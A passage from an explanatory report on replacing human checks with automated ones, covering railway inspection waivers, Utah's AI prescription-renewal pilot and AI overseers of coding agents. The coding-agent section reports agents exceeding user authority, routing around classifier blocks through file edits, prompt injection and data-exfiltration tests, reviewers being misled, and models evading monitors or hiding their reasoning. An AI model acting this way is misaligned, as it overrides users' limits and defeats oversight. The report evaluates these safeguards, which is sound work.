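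Each railroad must now report how far it has reduced inspections, for example from two a week to an average of 1.2. It should also record the reason for each inspection. An extra inspection in hot weather can be excluded from the average only if the railroad has documented it.

Running automated and human checks side by side is less informative for track than for cervical smears. Reading a slide a second time doesn't change the slide, so researchers can work out what would have happened without the human reading. Track inspectors, however, get defects repaired, so continuing to inspect twice a week removes problems that might otherwise build up.

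Parallel running could still answer part of the question. Before withdrawing inspections, a railroad would be sensible to record which defects only the second weekly inspection found, how serious they were, and whether they could safely have waited for the next visit. But these records could not show whether inspectors would be more thorough if they came only once a week, or whether the railroad would cut staff and leave less time for each visit.

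Eventually, a regulator has to reduce visual inspections on some track and observe the results. It would learn the most by choosing that track at random and comparing it with similar track that keeps both visual and automated inspections. FRA instead lets railroads choose their waiver lines, and its annual reports compare conditions on those lines before and after. Railroads may choose lines that are already in good condition, and a mild winter or a new maintenance program could be mistaken for an effect of the waiver.

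Derailments are also too rare to show quickly whether safety has changed. If a third of the 382 track-caused derailments in 2020 had been on waiver track, that would be about 127 a year, and chance alone could easily raise or lower that number by 20. A 10% increase would add only 13 derailments, which would be hard to detect in one year. The real number on waiver track may well be lower, making an increase even harder to detect.

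### The first year

Union Pacific began operating under the waiver on March 29, 2026. BNSF followed in April on its southern lines, and its northern lines were due to follow in July. BMWED says it has confirmation that both railroads reduced visual inspections to one a week where the waiver was in effect. CSX gave notice that it would start on July 1, on routes including most of its busy East Coast corridor. By the union's count, nearly a third of the track miles of the largest US railroads would then be under the waiver. CSX declined to collect the optional data that could test the industry's claims about earlier detection, fewer injuries and greater efficiency.

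*AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), by the union BMWED, analyzes the first monthly reports. Three Union Pacific routes had exceeded the limit for severe defects, which under the reversion rule meant a return to two inspections a week. BNSF reported more than 1,000 miles of track that its machines had not tested, and Union Pacific reported more than 100. These gaps are serious because the railroads offered monthly measurement in place of the second inspection.

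Other findings in the union's letter are harder to interpret. People found about 3,573 defects and machines found 454, but most of the difference probably comes from defects that the machines don't measure. Inspectors also found defects on track that a machine had already checked, but some of these defects may have appeared after the machine passed. Union Pacific reported three derailments on waiver track in just over a month. Nobody can tell whether fewer inspections played a part without knowing what caused the derailments and how many those routes usually have.

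The union supports the *Secure Tracks Act*, published by the Office of Senator Baldwin, which would forbid waivers for alternative inspection methods that cannot detect every defect condition federal rules recognize as unsafe. Geometry equipment alone would fail this test, however well it performed. A combination of monthly geometry runs and weekly visual inspections might pass if "method" means the whole arrangement rather than just the machine, because together they cover the same types of defect as before, though less often.

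Norfolk Southern's track through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on August 2, according to the union. Trains derailed near the city on August 11 and October 23, after two other derailments earlier in the year. The area's congressman, John Joyce, wrote to FRA and the railroad to ask for an explanation, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps* (2026). On December 1, five more cars derailed in the city itself. One was carrying hazardous material, but none escaped and nobody was hurt. The derailment was the county's fifth on Norfolk Southern track in 2026 and the 20th since 2014, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona* (2026).

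Norfolk Southern said in October that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only as a supplement, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). If so, skipped inspections did not cause the August and October derailments, and the accidents are not evidence against the waiver. A year without accidents on that track would also not have shown that the second weekly inspection was unnecessary, because inspectors were still doing it.

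## Prescription renewals in Utah: doctors review the first cases, then withdraw

Utah's plan for prescription renewals sets out in advance when doctors will reduce their reviews, whereas several American railroads never reduced visual inspections during their test programs. The state lets an AI system made by the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. After that, doctors check a sample of 5% to 10% each month.

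A renewal authorizes more of a medicine when a prescription has run out. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, notes that only licensed prescribers can renew prescriptions, that nobody pays them to handle emailed requests, and that many long-term prescriptions change little over time.

### A temporary waiver of the licensing rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run what many call a regulatory sandbox. The government suspends specific rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision, to learn how a new product performs. The FDA required a trial of the retinal software before clinics could use it, but in a sandbox much of the evidence comes from use. That evidence can answer questions that a study on stored cases can't. However, patients use the system before anyone knows its error rate, so the safeguards matter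 more.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agrees not to enforce the law against unlicensed practice when the system renews a prescription within the agreed limits. It also won't act against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal. Patients keep their right to sue, and federal law still applies. The system went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on January 6, 2026.

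The list of about 190 medicines includes blood pressure drugs, antidepressants, contraceptives and ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen. It excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and controlled substances, which include opioid painkillers and ADHD stimulants. The system may not start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

A renewal takes five steps:

1. The patient creates an account and learns that they are dealing with an AI. An outside company verifies their identity to level 2 of NIST's guidelines.
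2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The system searches Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
4. The system asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and whether the medicine is working.
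5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to the pharmacy, labeled as an AI renewal. Otherwise a doctor decides.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review. Once doctors stop approving each renewal, the replacement will be partial, like AutoPap's.

### The evidence before launch

In its proposal, Doctronic relied on its own study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis did in 81%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study, which had no independent review, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions*. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

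Urgent care is a different task from renewal, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). An urgent-care clinician has to work out what is wrong today. Whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug depends on what has changed since the last prescription, such as kidney function, and one conversation may not reveal that. The study therefore doesn't show how often the system would notice that a medicine had become unsuitable.

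Agreement with clinicians is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses judged the system's performance superior in 36.1% of them. The two headline figures are hard to interpret together. The diagnoses differed in about 95 cases and the plans in only four, so in at least 91 cases the system and the clinician named different illnesses but agreed on the treatment. That can be reasonable, since rest and fluids suit many infections, but it suggests that agreeing on a plan was often easy or that the researchers counted loosely similar plans as a match.

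### What 250 patients can show

The signed agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients for all medicines combined. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* describes this phase as a review of 250 AI-generated prescriptions, and some accounts apply the number to each class of medicine.

If doctors found no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate would probably be below 1.2%, by the 3/n rule. That could still mean up to 1,200 wrong renewals in every 100,000. If there were no errors among the 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the limit would fall to 0.24%.

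Neither result would reveal much about rare but severe harm. Suppose one renewal in 5,000 causes a serious injury, such as internal bleeding. The chance of seeing no such injury would be 95% in 250 cases and 78% in 1,250. Yet at that rate, 100,000 renewals would seriously injure about 20 people.

The count also provides little evidence about individual medicines. The list has about 190, so 250 patients is little more than one per medicine, and most of those patients will be taking the most common drugs. If one patient in 20 renews a blood thinner, the first phase will include only about 12 such patients, and 12 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 22%. A rule of 250 patients per class of medicine would have applied the 1.2% limit to each class, but the list has at least nine classes, so it would have required at least 2,250 reviews.

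The agreement sets how many cases doctors must review, but not how good the results must be for the doctors to withdraw. It lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, without setting a threshold for any of them.

In the third phase, sampling a fixed percentage of renewals gives the least information when there are few patients, which is likely to be when the system has just begun to work alone. With 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample contains 50, and finding no errors among them would leave an error rate of up to 6% plausible. With 100,000 renewals, the sample would contain 5,000 and that limit would fall to 0.06%. Utah could avoid this problem by requiring a minimum number of reviews each month. It could also have doctors review a larger share of renewals for blood thinners than for allergy tablets. But sampling mainly reveals patterns of error, and at 5%, doctors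 would not review 19 of every 20 wrong renewals.

### Early results

In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

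These percentages allow a rough estimate of the miss rate, if "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription.

| Per 100 requests | Doctor would renew | Doctor would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| System referred to a doctor | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

Of the 25.8 requests that doctors would have held back, the system recommended renewal for 6.5, a miss rate of about 25%. This is hard to see in the 91% figure because most requests are suitable for renewal. If the system had approved every request, doctors would still have agreed with 74% of them. The table also shows that 250 patients provide little evidence about misses. If each made one request, doctors would hold back only about 65. Even if the system caught all 65, its true miss rate could be as high as 4.5%.

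A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and usually agreed with the system's decision, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Using that figure lowers the miss rate to about 10%. But because the second doctor saw only disputed renewals, the second review could raise the approval figure but not lower it, as in FDA's example of two tests.

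In its presentation *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah told the medical licensing board that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. Agreement between doctors is a sensible benchmark, since two careful doctors can disagree about a renewal. But to measure it properly, two doctors would have to judge the same ordinary requests independently, without first seeing the system's recommendation.

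Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, judging each one on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about signs of bleeding, or the patient left out a recent diagnosis, the doctor could easily miss the problem too. Minutes from the Utah Medical Board (2026) show that its chair, Alan Smith, raised the danger of omitted medical history in May. The state has begun an independent review, which would be more informative if doctors interviewed some patients again instead of only rereading the records.

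About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page about the pilot from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. This is weak evidence for withdrawing the doctors, because in the first phase they could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

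### Objections and replies

The medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Smith told The Philadelphia Inquirer that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. A blood thinner, for example, becomes dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

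*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for preventive care. Even when renewing the medicine is correct, the patient could therefore miss a checkup that would have found another problem.

Medical associations raised two kinds of objection. John Whyte, speaking for the American Medical Association, said that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions", according to Fortune (2026). Even a very low error rate would not answer that objection. The American College of Physicians (2026) also wants AI to support doctors rather than replace them, but it asked for independent, peer-reviewed studies, before the system acts alone, of whether it misses significant problems or wrongly approves or denies renewals. It noted that agreement rates alone do not establish safety.

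The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle made a similar point in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). These replies address the immediate danger, but not the objection to later phases. The board unanimously ratified its letter in May and has since formed a working group with the office.

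The office made a stronger argument in its memorandum by comparing the system with ordinary practice rather than a careful consultation. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals from a queue with limited review, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency supply without the prescriber's approval. The office conceded that the comparison is incomplete, partly because a local pharmacist may know the patient. Utah also has no measured error rate for doctors working through such a queue, but it could get one by having the same reviewers judge a random sample of ordinary renewals.

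The memorandum also recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records but not require them to. One reason was access, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Another was that the list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. This second reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which mentions that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring current laboratory results for some blood thinners.

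Outside criticism led to changes. Clinicians who reviewed the drug list before launch had left flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, on it, but the state removed flecainide after board members raised concerns. The office also proposed that patients taking any of three blood thinners answer the system's questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days.

### Supervision and liability

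A board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the pilot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The state consulted clinicians before launch and lists several in a separate advisory group on AI in health care.

The FDA has taken a hands-off approach. It told the same reporter that it had not authorized any AI chatbots, and Doctronic would not say whether it had sought permission. The company considers its system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, rather than a medical device. If that view prevails, software that renews prescriptions for a heart drug may not need the federal review required for software that screens photographs of the eye.

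Liability for errors is also unclear. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not yet decided whether such a company bears the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor.

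### Autumn 2026

Around August, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every renewal for 1,000 patients. If the parties have changed the requirement to 10%, doctors would review renewals for about 100 patients in the second phase, and a clean record across both phases would support a limit of about 0.9% instead of 0.24%.

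On October 12, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described reduced oversight as a future step, so doctors had apparently not withdrawn from any class of medicine. The agreement's first 12 months ended later that month, and it allows only one extension, of up to 12 more months. That may be too short for the full plan. If the first 250 patients take eight months, the next 1,000 would take 32 months at the same pace.

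Utah is extending the approach to other companies. Yesil reports that August AI and Nolla Health are moving into renewals for chronic disease and first prescriptions for acne, and the state has asked the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Starting a treatment differs from continuing one, so good results from Doctronic would be weak evidence for a system that writes first prescriptions.

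By January 2026, Arizona and Texas had created AI sandboxes and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

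## AI systems that approve the actions of other AI systems

In Utah's pilot, an AI system renews prescriptions and doctors check its decisions. In software development, AI systems now often check the work of other AI systems.

The system being checked is usually a coding agent, a program built on a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. One wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, so companies first built these agents to ask the user before risky steps. The user read the command and allowed or refused it. Companies that run many agents can also have staff read the logs, which record what each agent did and often its written reasoning. An AI system that takes over either job is called an AI overseer, and the system whose actions it judges is called the overseen model.

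No law specifically required the user's approval. The companies that make the agents introduced it themselves, so they could remove it without asking a regulator.

### How well people check an agent's commands

One reason to replace the user as reviewer is the number of approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions by coding agents would have interrupted a user under manual approval. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take two hours. An agent left to work overnight would also stop at the first approval prompt.

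Another reason is that people approve almost everything. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may do so because they prefer another approach, not because the plan is dangerous.

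Anthropic gathered more direct evidence by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's AI overseer blocked 89% of the same commands.

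| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI overseer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| AI overseer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester as a second check would have helped very little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the overseer allowed, so the two together would have missed 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the overseer alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those commands.

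The testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The overseer's refusal rate did not change.

The experiment may exaggerate how careless developers are, because the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. It also measured misses but not false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the experiment used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 trials are weaker evidence about the overseer than they seem.

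Studies from other fields, such as the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, also show that people are poor at catching a machine's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (Radiology, 2023) found the same among professionals. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category, but only about 46% when it suggested a wrong one.

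A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

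### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's replacement for the prompts is called auto mode. It first appeared as a research preview for one type of business subscription, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans, and in October the company announced it would extend this to most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode decides which actions to check. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks them. Auto mode also suspends users'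 broadest permission rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage considers the same information, reasoning step by step, and can overrule the block. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

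The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't cause the classifier to judge a dangerous action safe. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them (prompt injection). A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The drawback is that the classifier cannot always determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

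The classifier has to judge both whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent found a set of branches on the shared server and tried to delete them all. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

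After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The session returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This works as a reversion rule, but like the one for railroads, it would not be triggered if the automated check started to miss more problems.

### The published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the wider release.

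| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would catch about nine of them and raise about 850 false alarms. Both stages would catch about eight and raise 40. Anthropic accepts about one more missed dangerous action to avoid roughly 800 false alarms.

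A stricter setting would send users back to clicking through prompts sooner, although a single false alarm does little harm because the agent usually just tries something else. With a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach the 20-block limit that brings the prompts back after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. OpenAI made a similar trade-off for an AI system that reviews finished code, accepting slightly more misses because users tend to bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms.

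The 17% miss rate is the most relevant of these figures because the actions were real, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this with different instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

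Later tests gave lower miss rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that had succeeded. Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across seen and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

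Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Because repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent, the 3/n rule should be applied to the 72 scenarios, which gives an upper limit of about 4% on the success rate. The test shows little about the classifier itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even when permission checks, including the classifier, were switched off.

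An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave much worse results for Claude Code's auto mode. It used tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 142 of the agent's 253 actions exceeded its authority, and auto mode blocked only 27 of them, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 20% of the acceptable actions.

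The summary's figures imply that 51 of the 142 excessive actions never reached the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes much of the problem to file edits, which auto mode allows inside the project folder without a check. An agent can sometimes edit a file to do what the classifier would have blocked as a command. The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 excessive actions that did reach it.

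This result is consistent with the 17% figure because the tasks were much more ambiguous than ordinary ones. It shows that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has stated the limits. The test also counted everything the agent did, which is more useful for a user who wants to know how much harm could get through.

### Who decided that this was good enough

Anthropic itself decided that the classifier could replace a human reviewer. It makes both the classifier and the model it oversees, sells the product that contains them, and chose the tests. It brought in outside testers and published both favorable and unfavorable figures. But it did not publish a performance goal or a non-inferiority margin before the tests, so it had not publicly stated what result would stop the release.

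The company asked whether auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". If the testers in its experiment are typical, such a user catches about one dangerous command in seven, which is a low standard. In its first account, the company called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who has switched off the checks, even with a 17% miss rate. The case for it therefore resembles the case for the retinal software, which was strongest for patients who would otherwise have had no exam.

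Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. The comparison is weak because it covers only flagged sessions. If the company flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, the rate of serious harm would be 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Users may also choose manual approval for riskier work.

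Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This has a clear commercial benefit, but it also gives users fewer chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on.

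### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a comparable feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. When Codex needs to go beyond those limits, it asks for permission. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate AI agent reviews these requests instead of the user, while the limits stay the same.

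Of the 10,000 actions in the example, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so people made three decisions instead of 720.

Trębacz and colleagues tested for false alarms by running the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This test treats the users' approvals as correct, although the same article says that tired or inexpert users approve commands they don't understand. Some of the 0.9% that the reviewer refused may have been dangerous.

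OpenAI measured misses mainly on artificial cases, because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The AI reviewer caught 90.3% of cases in which an agent went too far on its own initiative. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, reveal secrets or upload data. When the test also included attempts to delete or tamper with data, it caught 90.2%, though most of the additional misses were not serious, according to the article. These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because each company wrote its own test.

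OpenAI also decided for itself that the results were good enough, first for its own staff and then for customers. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this type of system ever to provide firm guarantees. They also don't present the reviewer as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

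### Monitoring after the fact

Auto mode and Auto-review act before a command runs. Other AI overseers do work closer to that of a person who reads logs, checking records of what agents have done and alerting people to anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, written for customers who build their own products on its models, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor detects a problem, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action.

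Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that by March 2026, OpenAI's monitor had checked tens of millions of sessions by the company's own coding agents and sent about 1,000 to people. People could not read every session in full. If there were 20 million sessions and each took five minutes, the work would occupy more than 800 people for a year. But if people see only the one session in 20,000 that the monitor sends them, they learn almost nothing about what it misses unless they also read a random sample of the rest.

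OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the newer system. It has four automated layers:

- activation probes, which look for warning signs in the overseen model's internal activity
- an AI reviewer
- an AI agent that investigates
- a further automated investigation

People then respond to what these layers find. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has testers try to defeat it. Recorded incidents are a limited test because they include only problems that someone or something had already detected. The audits could reveal undetected problems if the auditors don't rely on the same signals as the monitor.

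AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers run internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). The article proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies and test specific claims, for example that monitors cover every place where agents run and would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which has announced a pilot of this kind with OpenAI and so has an interest in the idea. The proposal would still address an obvious weakness, since developers usually test their own monitors.

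Developers do not describe their monitors as reliable enough to use on their own, and models have evaded them in some tests. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic and others increasingly worry that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch less as models improve. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

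One response is to monitor the model's internal activity instead. Anthropic already uses such monitors in production, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. A company might therefore use both kinds of monitor, though this helps only to the extent that they miss different things.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" (humans) can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and controlling critical infrastructure. Ordinary programming is not classed as high-risk, so Article 14 generally doesn't apply to a coding agent's commands.

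Article 14 allows some use of an AI overseer, because it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. A company could let an AI overseer judge individual actions while a person supervises the whole system, receives alerts and can stop it. But the AI overseer cannot be the natural person that Article 14 requires. If the person sees only what the overseer flags, it is doubtful whether the oversight is effective, since the person won't notice anything the overseer misses.

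The EU AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a police database for faces from a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and a second algorithm cannot count as one of the two. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The requirement also doesn't cover software that only confirms a claimed identity, for example by comparing a selfie with a passport photo. The Act doesn't specify how accurate the people checking a match must be.

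The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would have applied Article 14, which requires human oversight, to the listed high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest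 the decision.

Adding an AI overseer does not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because the decision is still based solely on automated processing. Where an exception allows such a decision, an AI overseer could be a useful extra safeguard, but it cannot provide any human intervention that Article 22 requires.

A person who merely signs off may not be enough either. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture doesn't count. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A company whose reviewers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would find it hard to argue that the review was meaningful.

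### No regulator has had to decide

No regulator appears to have approved an AI overseer to replace a human reviewer required by law. Auto mode and Auto-review did not need such approval because they replaced a check that the companies had created.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies advanced AI but does not license it. Its *Technical primer*, published on December 2, 2026, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

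If a company wanted an AI system to take over a human review that a regulator had ordered, the regulator would have to decide whether to allow it. In Utah, for example, Doctronic could ask to have a second AI system, instead of doctors, check the monthly sample of prescription renewals.

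## What the decisions have in common and where they differ

A regulator who received such a request could draw on eight earlier decisions. The table's entries for smears, eye screening and mammography describe AutoPap in 1998, IDx-DR in 2018 and the Swedish MASAI trial.

| Case | Check replaced | Comparator | Reference standard | Size of the evidence | Limits on scope | What brings the human back | Who ran the tests |
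|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injectable drugs, EU | Inspecting each container by eye | Human inspectors, on the same containers | The inspectors' own repeated verdicts | No fixed size; 50 human verdicts per container at LEO Pharma | Known types of defect | Unclear results, at the manufacturer's choice; people always inspect a sample | The manufacturer |
| Cervical smears, US | First reading of a slide | Routine human reading of the same slides | Review of slides on which the two methods disagreed | More than 25,000 slides | 25% of slides, none designated high-risk | A higher risk ranking | The manufacturer |
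| Eye screening, US | A doctor's reading of eye photographs | Performance goals | Grades from three expert readers | 900 people enrolled | Adults with no earlier diagnosis; one camera | A positive result or unusable photographs | The manufacturer, with an outside firm holding the data |
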